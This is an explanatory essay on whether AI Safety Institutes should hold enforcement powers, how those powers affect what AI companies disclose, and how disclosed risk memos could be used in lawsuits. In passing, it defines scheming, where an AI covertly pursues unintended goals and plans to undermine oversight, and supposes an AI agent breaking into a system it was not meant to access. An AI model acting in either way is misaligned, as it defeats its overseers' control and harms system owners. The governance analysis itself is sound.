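# Should AI Safety Institutes be regulators? Enforcement powers and what companies disclose

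## What is an AI Safety Institute, and what makes a body a regulator?

An AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. Most institutes advise ministers and companies, but they cannot fine a company, stop a release or compel a company to show them a model. A regulator can impose binding requirements on companies and penalise those that break them. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, tests models much as an institute does and is also a regulator.

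One argument against giving the institutes enforcement powers is that companies speak more freely to a body that cannot act on what they say. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the companies have to disclose and which powers an institute lacks.

### What the companies know

The companies that build the most capable models learn what those models can do before anyone else does. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies. There was no common standard for their quality, nobody outside could verify the results, and developers lacked a clear channel for passing information to government. This concerned the department because it doubted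 that governments could make effective policy for a technology they understood so poorly.

Companies can also lack information that governments have. A company that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a weapon may not have the secret knowledge needed to test it properly, and the department argued that only governments could run such evaluations. A company can therefore benefit from letting official testers in, even where no law requires it.

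The "information" governments want from AI companies, loosely defined, includes access to the models themselves. This may mean access to the version customers will use, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Before release, only the developer can provide this access. Once a model is on sale, a government needs much less help, since its testers can sign up like any customer. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. For example, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the American institute's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

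The company will also have its own test results. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model the staff tested, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and which runs they discarded. An institute with good access to the model can repeat some of these tests to check the results.

An AI Safety Institute cannot reproduce a company's internal risk assessments through its own testing. In these documents, staff weigh test results, argue over how serious they are and recommend whether to release the model. The assessments record what the company knew and which risks it decided to accept.

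Incidents are events that have already happened, such as a criminal getting past a model's safeguards, an AI agent breaking into a system it was not meant to access, or a thief copying a model's weights. Victims or the police discover some incidents, but others may leave a trace only in the company's logs.

Companies also have early, unconfirmed worries. For example, an engineer might see a model do something odd during training, fail to reproduce it, and mention it to a colleague. There may be no written record. These worries may be the most valuable information a company has for a government that wants warning, and they are also the easiest to withhold.

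Compelled disclosure, information that a company gives because the law requires it, works best for access to models and finished documents. Officials can describe a model or a test report precisely enough to demand it, and they can tell whether they got it. They cannot ask for a suspicion they have never heard of, and a duty to report "any concern" would leave the company to decide what counts as one. Learning about a company's worries therefore depends far more on voluntary disclosure, which no legal duty requires, and on candour, the willingness to share what is unfavourable, uncertain or unrequested. If enforcement does make companies more guarded, it should mostly reduce what they share about their worries, and access to models could well improve under the same law.

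### How the institutes began

The UK's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it also hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The founding paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to run evaluations, do basic safety research and set up channels for exchanging information voluntarily.

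The department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." The institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

The US government announced its institute in the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024. Britain's body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI", as Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and the American centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

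*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the fullest early description of the model. It treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave and finds the same traits in each. They are technical bodies with specialists at their core. The UK and the US both hired well-known researchers, and the American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. All three are part of government, which gives them public money and access to sensitive information from other agencies, but they have no regulatory powers. They focus on the safety of advanced models and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments.

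Araujo and colleagues give two reasons why the first institutes had no regulatory powers. The first is that such powers bring bureaucracy, because a body that makes important decisions about other people has to show that it is transparent and fair, and the procedures for doing so take time and staff. The first institutes were small and quick, and could keep up with a field that changes faster than most areas of policy. The second reason is that having no powers kept them out of some of the politics surrounding such an economically important industry.

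These are the researchers' opinions about why the arrangement worked, and ministers may have had other reasons in mind. Neither reason concerns how candid companies are, so one could accept both and still think that companies would tell a regulator just as much.

However, they also suggest that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refuses to cooperate voluntarily risks tougher enforcement later. They report no company saying so. But if they are right, the voluntary system has relied on the possibility of a compulsory one, and nobody can credit its results purely to the absence of a threat.

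### Four powers in one word

To call a body a "regulator" is to run together at least four legal powers:

- to demand documents and answers;
- to enter premises or test a product, whether or not its maker agrees;
- to order changes, such as a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal from the market;
- to punish, usually with a fine.

The powers to demand and to test are information powers. The powers to order changes and to punish are enforcement powers.

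Many familiar regulators hold all of these powers, which is perhaps why the word "regulator" obscures the fact that the powers are separate. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts the American institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes what it learns and sets national safety standards. That agency can also order recalls and seek fines. It doesn't need manufacturers' cooperation for its crash ratings, because it can buy the cars from dealers.

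Other bodies hold only some of these powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, can subpoena records and enter an accident site, but after finding the cause it can only recommend changes. A criminal court can fine a company heavily but employs no inspectors. A government doesn't have to grant all four powers together, so a proposal to "make the institute a regulator" is incomplete until it specifies which ones.

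The institutes test unreleased models, which looks like an inspector's work, but they do so by agreement with the companies. In 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, assessments after it and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The British institute also relies on goodwill, which can fail for reasons that have little to do with the institute. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but had no legal right to it in the meantime.

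The table shows what each body could do in late 2026. The entries for Japan are based on the 2024 account by Araujo and colleagues.

| Body | Parent | Demand information | Enter or test | Order changes | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | No | By agreement only | No | No |
| US CAISSI (formerly Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | NIST, Department of Commerce | No | By agreement only | No | No |
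| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | No | No power to compel | No | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes | Yes, can test models | Yes | Yes |

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, so Araujo and colleagues were too broad when they wrote that the AI Office regulates the whole AI market in the Union. The Office focuses on general-purpose models, the kind that the institutes test. Formally, the Act gives the powers to the Commission, which acts through the Office.

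Unlike the other two, Japan's institute planned to draw on evaluations done by its foreign partners and announced that it would carry out no research and development itself. How much a company tells such a body matters less than how much it tells the UK or US institute.

### Who stands behind the institute

An institute's parent department matters more than it might seem, because an institute with no powers of its own is still part of a government that has many.

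Britain's AI Security Institute used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among others, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) stated that responsibility for the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the prime minister. By October the institute and the Cabinet Office were issuing joint announcements, including the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). At the end of November, the institute's web page for the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors de Zoete and Burnikell, still had a footer placing the institute in the old department. The institute is best described as part of the Cabinet Office, though the paperwork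 may not be complete. The move did not make it any more of a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that it had no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that getting one would take legislation.

In Washington the centre's formal parent has stayed the same, but it has become less clear who controls the centre. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to the same report, six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics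 feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding than its $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a statute could protect an institute from sudden reorganisation without giving it any power over companies. A body can have independence from politicians or power over industry without having the other. The centre's current duties also include one that is odd for a neutral tester, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", in NIST's words.

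An institute that cannot punish a company may still pass what it learns from that company to an official who can. The British institute's founding paper promised to share findings, where appropriate, with policymakers and regulators as well as with companies and the public. The American centre coordinates its evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. A lack of enforcement powers does not prevent this sharing. To prevent it, a government would need a firewall, a rule that stops one part of an organisation from passing information to another.

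## Why might enforcement powers make companies share less?

An institute can pass on what it learns, so before sharing information, a company has to consider who else may receive it. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) presented this worry as a reason for companies to confide in institutes. They worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and wanted companies to report dangerous abilities much earlier.

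Earlier that year, the leading developers had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but the commitments did not specify exactly what to share or when. Pistillo and Stix proposed that companies tell an institute about "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous, as soon as internal tests detect them. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model must grasp that people can affect it before it can plan to undermine their oversight, so a company could report that simpler skill as an early warning.

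Such a report contains bad news about an unreleased product, so companies will volunteer it only to a recipient they trust.

### The candour argument

Pistillo and Stix chose the institutes partly because they have technical staff and do not compete with AI companies. They also argued from the institutes' lack of powers:

1. Fear of legal liability can stop companies sharing information, mainly when others could use what a company discloses about a risk in legal proceedings.
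2. Most institutes are not regulators.
3. Companies can therefore share information with them "unfiltered".

They treated the EU AI Office as an exception, and suggested legal protections that might prevent "an information sharing deadlock" there.

Araujo and colleagues reported that most AI safety institutes are not regulators, and this is still true. But the lack of enforcement powers makes companies more willing to share only if the liability they fear comes from the institute itself, as a regulator's fine would. Companies can also be sued by injured customers, whose lawyers may be able to obtain a document whether or not the institute that received it has any powers. Withholding powers from an institute therefore removes one source of liability but may leave the others untouched.

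The evidence for the claim about liability is also thin. Pistillo and Stix cite one source for it, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly a survey. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that leading AI companies might be expected to follow, and asked how much they agreed with each. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at AI companies.

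None of the survey's 50 statements concerned liability. The concern came up in a one-hour online workshop that the researchers held while the survey was still open. They asked the 21 participants what stood in the way of best practices, and the paper lists eleven obstacles they raised. The last is "liability concerns", such as the possibility that information about risks a company had identified and disclosed could become evidence in lawsuits against it. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether someone at a company raised the point or how many others agreed.

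The source therefore shows that a well-informed person raised the problem in 2023, but not that any company had ever withheld anything because of it. The example is also about lawsuits, the kind of liability that an institute's lack of powers does least to prevent. When the researchers asked the same participants how to make progress, a central theme of the answers was the need for enforcement.

The survey weakly suggests that company staff were wary of governments. While 96% of respondents agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other, only 73% agreed that companies should notify a government before deploying a powerful model. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff rated prior notice 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for people at think tanks and non-profits. But the difference was not statistically significant, and Schuett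 and colleagues did not ask anyone for reasons. Company staff were also the group most in favor of publishing the results of internal risk assessments, which seems surprising if they were worried about lawsuits.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a costly environmental review that the Coors Brewing Company carried out at its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The review found that beer spilled during manufacture was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about. Any company that knew of the case would have a reason to prefer sharing information with a body that could not seek fines.

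### A simple decision model

Suppose a company has a piece of unwelcome information, such as a test result showing that its new model gave real help with building a weapon. Let B be what the company gains by telling an official body, which might include expert help and goodwill. Let C be the expected cost of leaks. Let q be the chance that the information reaches an enforcer, s the chance that the enforcer then imposes a sanction, and L the company's loss from that sanction. L includes more than fines, because an order to delay a release could easily cost a company more than a fine if it is racing its rivals.

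The company shares with an adviser, a body that has no enforcement powers, if

B > q × s × L + C.

If the recipient is a regulator, the information has already reached an enforcer, so q is 1. But a regulator may also be able to punish the company for hiding things. Let F be the penalty for hiding the information and d the chance that the regulator detects it. The company then shares if

B + d × F > s × L + C.

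The table shows the results for B = 2, L = 50, s = 0.1 and C = 1. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Recipient | Cost of sharing | Does the company share? |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, q = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 + 1 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Adviser, q = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 + 1 = 2.5 | No |
| Regulator, no penalty for hiding | 0.1 × 50 + 1 = 6 | No |
| Regulator, d = 0.2 | 6 | Only if F is above 20 |
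| Regulator, d = 0.02 | 6 | Only if F is above 200 |

With these numbers, the candour argument holds. The company tells the adviser, but it tells the regulator only if d × F, the chance of detection times the penalty for concealment, is greater than 4. A regulator that detects one concealment in five needs a penalty of just over 20. If it detects only one in fifty, the penalty must exceed 200, which is four times the sanction for the underlying problem. Legislatures may be reluctant to punish concealment more harshly than the problem itself.

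However, the adviser loses its advantage once q rises above 0.2, because the company then stops talking to it as well. Lacking enforcement powers therefore does little to encourage disclosure if companies expect an institute to pass what they say to a regulator. Britain's institute promised at its founding to share findings with regulators where appropriate, so its q is not zero.

The benefit B also matters. Suppose it falls to 0.5 because the finding is embarrassing and the company sees little to gain from outside help. The company won't tell an adviser, because the expected cost of leaks alone exceeds the benefit. It will tell a regulator if d × F is above 5.5. Whatever the benefit, the company has more reason to tell the regulator than the adviser once d × F exceeds (1 − q) × s × L, which here is 4.5. The candour argument is therefore strongest for information that companies already partly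 want to share.

F and L also punish different things, since a company pays F for concealing a risk and L for having it. A government could give a body the power to demand information, have a court fine companies that conceal it, and still keep q at 0.1. The company would then share whenever B + d × F was above 1.5. Even if B were zero and d were 0.2, an F above 7.5 would be enough. In this model, companies hold back because they might be punished for the risk itself, and a power to demand answers only makes them share more.

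The model is crude. A company caught hiding a problem will probably be penalised for the problem as well as the concealment, which lowers the necessary F from 20 to 15 when d is 0.2 (and from 200 to 195 when d is 0.02). Companies can also choose something between sharing and hiding, such as sending a true account that has been carefully edited with a lawyer's help. The word "unfiltered" suggests that Pistillo and Stix had this in mind. Such editing is harder to detect than outright concealment, so d is lower, and a regulator may lose some candour even if it receives every document it asks for.

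### When silence is bad news

The model also leaves out what officials conclude when a company says nothing. Economists have studied the same question about sellers who know more than their customers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many but may stay silent about it, though not lie. A sensible customer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because if it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" on it and charged more. By the same reasoning, the customer should assume that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. Sellers can foresee this, so they do best to disclose everything they know. The result holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good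 News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

An institute can draw the same inference as the customer. If a developer shares its results on every standard test except the one for biological weapons, the institute should suspect that the missing result is bad. On this view, companies would have to disclose a good deal even to an institute that could not demand it.

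But Grossman's result depends on conditions that often fail for AI companies. One is that others can easily check the claim, as they can with a diamond's weight but not with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world". An institute with access can check a company's score on a named test of a named model by running the test again. A company's statement that it has managed a risk responsibly is harder to check, much like the doctor's boast.

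Officials can infer the worst from a company's silence only if disclosure also has almost no downside for the company. A company with reason to fear leaks might stay silent even if it has nothing bad to report.

The most serious problem with applying Grossman's argument to an institute is that the institute usually cannot tell whether a company has any early worries to share. Grossman's customers, by contrast, know that the seller has counted the apples. A company that keeps quiet about a worry looks the same as one that has none, so the institute learns almost nothing from a company's silence.

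In Grossman's model, customers punish silence by paying less. An adviser that suspects the worst can do little more than tell ministers or the public, which a company may be able to tolerate. A regulator with power over releases could treat a missing result as a failed test and block the model's release. Where the theory holds, companies therefore have more reason to disclose to a regulator than to an adviser.

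### Making confession cheaper than silence

Regulators can also reward companies for coming forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a standard economic model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. If the fine for an offence is 100 and the authorities catch one offender in five, an offender who keeps quiet pays 20 on average. If the authorities charge 19 to anyone who confesses, confession becomes the better choice, and the deterrent is nearly as strong as before. Kaplow and Shavell found that the authorities also save the effort of detecting people who report themselves, and that those people face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

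In the decision model, this lowers L for companies that disclose and leaves F unchanged. Halving L to 25 reduces what a company loses by sharing with the regulator from 6 to 3.5. At a detection rate of 0.2, the necessary F falls from 20 to 7.5. A government can therefore adjust how much companies that disclose have to fear punishment.

The discount needed to make confession worthwhile depends on the chance of detection. If the fine is 100 and the authorities catch only one offender in fifty, offenders who stay silent pay 2 on average, so the authorities have to forgive more than 98% of the fine. If they would never find out, no discount is large enough, and they would have to pay people to confess.

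Pfaff and Sanchirico add that the savings may be smaller than they look. Even if every offender confessed, the authorities would have to keep their investigators ready, because offenders confess only while they believe they might be caught. An AI regulator that relies on self-reporting would likewise need its own testers and investigators, good enough to make companies worry about being caught.

### The incentive not to test

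Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but companies often have to investigate to find out, and the law can give them a reason not to. Pfaff and Sanchirico mention that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for escaping emissions at just four sites in Texas. AI developers have a similar problem, since nobody can be sure what a new model can do until someone tests it.

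When a firm investigates a problem, it creates documents, and employees who learn of the problem might report it. Both make the authorities more likely to find out. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's examples, the authorities detect a given harm 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not.

To add invented costs to the example, suppose a firm suspects a problem that would do 100 worth of harm. Investigating costs 10 and fixing the problem costs 60, so society would gain if the firm did both. Once the firm has investigated, it has the right incentive to fix the problem only if its expected fine equals the harm. At a 30% detection rate, that requires a fine of about 333. But a firm that has not investigated faces that fine only 15% of the time, so its expected fine is 50. That is less than the 70 it would spend on investigating and fixing the problem, so it prefers not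 to investigate.

A firm has even less reason to investigate a problem when fixing it would cost more than the harm it does. The firm would leave the problem alone, so investigating would only raise its chance of a fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico conclude that ordinary liability rules lead firms to investigate too little.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to penalize firms for not investigating. In the example, a fine of 667 for firms that did not investigate would raise the expected cost of ignorance to 100, and the firm would investigate. But regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine on how the violation came to light. Suppose the authorities find a revealing document in 70% of the cases where they catch a firm that investigated, and in 20% of the cases where the firm did not. They could then fine a firm one and a third times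 the harm if they found such a document and eight times the harm if they did not. (The article prints "one-third", but its sums only work with one and a third.) A firm with an incriminating document pays much less because the document is a sign that it investigated.

Most people, and much of the law, judge a company more harshly if it knew about a danger and did nothing than if it didn't know. If regulators and courts apply this distinction too strictly, AI developers will have a reason not to run tests that could embarrass them. A company that has never checked whether its model can help someone make a weapon has no result to disclose, and nobody can accuse it of hiding one.

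It is harder to say how much of this incentive comes from enforcement powers. Lawsuits also create it, so it exists even in countries whose institute has no powers. A regulator, unlike an adviser, can counter it by ordering companies to run tests. This works for tests that officials already know they want, but does little for open-ended exploration, in which researchers probe a model without knowing what they are looking for. A company worried about what it might find could quietly do less of this exploration.

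Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may report their milder violations in the hope that the authorities will look less closely for serious ones, so a regulator should not take frequent reports of minor violations as evidence of candour. Forgiving too much is also a risk. Guerrero and Innes studied American state laws on self-auditing and found that limited protections tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

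### What a demand can reach

The chance of detecting concealment, d, varies widely with the kind of information a company holds. The table shows roughly how d varies and what a demand backed by a penalty could achieve for each kind.

| Information | Would officials notice if the company withheld it? | What a demand can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Yes, at once | Access, though not help in using it well |
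| Results of standard tests | Probably, if they can repeat the tests | The scores, and the methods if officials ask for them |
| Internal risk assessments | Probably, if the company is known to write them | The document, perhaps in more guarded wording next time |
| Incidents | Sometimes, through victims or the police | Reports of those that would probably come out anyway |
| Early, unconfirmed worries | Hardly ever | Very little |

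In the first rows d is high, so a moderate penalty is enough and a regulator should do at least as well as an adviser. In the last row d is close to zero, so d × F is close to zero however large F is, and the company will tell a regulator about an early worry only if B is greater than s × L + C. With the earlier numbers, s must be below 0.02, which means the company must believe that the chance of a sanction for what it says is less than one in fifty. An adviser can offer that assurance more easily. A regulator could too if it had a firm reputation for never acting against a company based on an early warning, but it would have to earn that reputation and could lose it in a single case like that of Coors.

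Internal risk assessments may be the most awkward case. Employees who expect a regulator to read their assessment may write it less candidly, or settle the difficult questions in conversation instead of in writing. The regulator would receive every assessment but learn less from each, and the company's own managers would learn less too. Fear of lawsuits could have the same effect.

The boundary between what officials can demand and what companies must volunteer can also change. Pistillo and Stix complained in 2024 that both the mandatory rules and the voluntary promises were vague about what companies should report, and when. They proposed an agreed list of precursory capabilities, arranged by how close each one is to real danger. If developers and institutes settled on such a list, officials could ask for a test of each item by name. A regulator could then demand some of the information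 that now depends on companies' candour, which would weaken Pistillo and Stix's case for giving the recipient no enforcement powers.

### Leaks to rivals

Companies have reasons for secrecy unrelated to punishment. Pistillo and Stix describe two dangers from leaks. A hostile government could learn from test results how to obtain a dangerous ability. Rival developers could learn how far a company has got and cut corners on safety to catch up.

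In the decision model this is C, which appears in both conditions. If C rises from 1 to 2, the company stops sharing with the adviser even when q is zero, and the regulator needs d × F to exceed 5 instead of 4. So when a company refuses to show something to an institute, fear of enforcement may not be the reason. If it isn't, removing or withholding the institute's enforcement powers would not help.

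There is less evidence than one might expect that companies withhold information for fear of rivals. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the least popular of the 50 practices was notifying other developers before deploying a powerful model, which only 42% supported. But company staff rated it higher than people at think tanks and non-profits did, so company secrecy is unlikely to explain the result. Again, Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, and the differences were not significant.

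Good security reduces C whoever holds the information. Pistillo and Stix want institutes to protect a finding more strictly the closer it comes to a dangerous capability, and to classify it as a state secret if necessary. They point out that British and American freedom of information laws have exemptions for national security. A regulator can use these protections as well as an adviser can, and might even be the safer recipient if the statute that created it made it a crime for its staff to disclose the information.

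Pistillo and Stix also want institutes to warn each other when a model reaches a precursory capability, provided the recipient can keep the information secure. Each additional recipient could leak the information. Their network also includes the EU AI Office, which is a regulator. If the British institute passed a company's warning to the Office, q would be 1 even though the company had spoken only to an adviser. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall inside the Office between the staff who do an institute's work and those who enforce the law. Without one, their plan for sharing between institutes would undermine their argument for companies confiding in institutes.

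## How can a risk that a company discloses be used against it in court?

Suppose a developer finds, two months before release, that its new model can guide someone with little training through much of the work of making a biological weapon. The developer sends an AI safety institute a memo describing the tests, the safeguards it plans to add and its doubts about whether they will work. A year later someone uses the model in an attack, and the victims' families sue. Their lawyers might get the memo from the company, the institute or another agency, or through a freedom-of-information request or a leak.

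### The company's own copy

In American civil cases, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other that are relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged (legally protected, as a lawyer's advice usually is). A request for all the company's communications with government about the model's risks would cover the memo, whoever in government received it. In England, each side must usually disclose documents that damage its own case as well as those that support it. Courts in continental Europe have traditionally ordered less disclosure, though the EU has changed this for claims about defective products.

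Even without the memo, the families might prove what the company knew, because they could also demand the test results, emails and draft risk assessments behind it. But the memo adds a short, dated account of the danger, approved by a senior person. A jury may find that more persuasive than a spreadsheet of scores, and the company can't easily dismiss it as one engineer's opinion.

Papers exchanged in discovery often stay private, but those filed in court can become public. In December 2026 a federal judge in California rejected most of OpenAI's request to seal ChatGPT's conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence. The judge found that OpenAI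 had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, but she withheld the conversations about making weapons and explosives. A court that treated the memo the same way would hide its technical details but let the public read that the company knew of the danger. But a judge might give more weight to the confidentiality of a report to government than to that of a chat log.

### The institute's copy

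The families could also send the institute a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, whose staff cannot hand over documents for other people's lawsuits without approval from the department's lawyers. If those lawyers refuse, the families have to challenge the decision in federal court. An English court can order a body outside the case to disclose documents, but the government can object on public-interest grounds such as national security. All this is slower than asking the company, so it makes most sense if the families' lawyers want something the company doesn't have, such as the institute's internal notes.

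Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies without bringing a lawsuit. Pistillo and Stix thought that the British institute most likely marked what developers sent it as "official-sensitive-commercial". Such a marking tells officials how to handle a document, but they still need an exemption in the law to withhold it. These are the exemptions most likely to apply:

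| Law | National security | Company secrets | Do officials weigh the public interest in release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act | Exemption 1, for classified information | Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information | No |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Section 24 | Section 41, for information given in confidence; section 43, for commercial interests | Yes under sections 24 and 43; under section 41 only in deciding whether release would be an unlawful breach of confidence |
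| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Article 4(1), for public security | Article 4(2), for commercial interests | Only for commercial interests |

The EU's AI Act adds its own duty of confidentiality.

With these exemptions, a memo about biological weapons is unlikely to be released through a request, whoever holds it. American law used to protect volunteered information more than compelled information. From 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington protected commercial information that a company had volunteered, as long as the company did not normally publish it. To withhold compelled information, the government generally had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), so volunteering is now less of an advantage.

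A law that requires companies to disclose information can also protect them. The research organisation LawAI points out that California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, keeps trade secrets out of the public reports that the government bases on developers' submissions.

Requests for information can still reveal that a confidential exchange took place. In September 2026 an American advocacy group sued the Commerce Department and three other federal bodies for details of the administration's voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The group had asked about the scheme, its legal authority and the participating companies. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a list of participants to decide which companies to ask for their correspondence, even though the list would contain none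 of their safety findings.

### Other agencies and leaks

An institute may pass the memo to an agency with enforcement powers. American agencies ask each other for companies' documents. In *Permian Corp. v. United States* (1981), the Department of Energy sought papers that a company had given to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The court held that the company had given up the confidentiality of its exchanges with its lawyers when it let the SEC see them. An enforcement agency that obtained the AI company's memo could open its own investigation and use the memo as evidence.

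The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California, shows how a leak can lead to a lawsuit. A lawyer who had worked for the Hollywood producer Marc Toberoff took copies of documents about the rights to Superman when he left. He sent them anonymously to DC Comics with a timeline of Toberoff's alleged plan to capture those rights. DC Comics gave the package to an outside lawyer and requested the same papers through discovery. A judge ordered some of them turned over, including the timeline, and a new suit against Toberoff was based on it.

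Plaintiffs can therefore benefit from leaked papers even without using them directly, because they learn what to ask for. The company's own staff could leak the memo even if it never went to an institute.

### What the memo would prove

In a negligence claim, the families must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Much depends on whether the company could have foreseen the danger. The memo would make it very hard to deny that it could. It would not prove the rest of the claim, since the company may have added sensible safeguards, and the attacker may have learned nothing from the model that wasn't available in a library. A memo about biological weapons would also do little to help a parent whose child came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot.

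What AI companies knew or could have known is already in dispute in lawsuits against them. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI may find it harder to plead ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge case, because it had banned the attacker's account about eight months before the shooting and did not alert the police. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence claims against OpenAI in October. The Florida and Tumbler Ridge disputes are partly about what the company knew of one user, while the imagined memo would bear on the more general question of whether the company could expect anyone to misuse its model in a particular way.

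American juries can also award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company usually has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent had that state of mind, and a memo signed by an executive helps the plaintiff prove it.

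In the best-known example, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was weak, and managers had gone ahead with the design. English courts award punitive damages only in rare cases.

Investors might also want the memo if the company had told them that its tests found no serious new risks. To win a claim under the main American rule against securities fraud, they would have to show that a statement about something important was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. The memo could prove both that the statement was false and that the company knew it. It would be less useful if the company had kept quiet, since the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure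 Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence breaks this rule only when it makes something the company did say misleading. Investors in UK-listed companies also have to prove that a director knew a published statement was false or was reckless about it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires a claimant to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the danger. The Directive covers software, including AI models, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its 1985 predecessor continues to cover earlier products.

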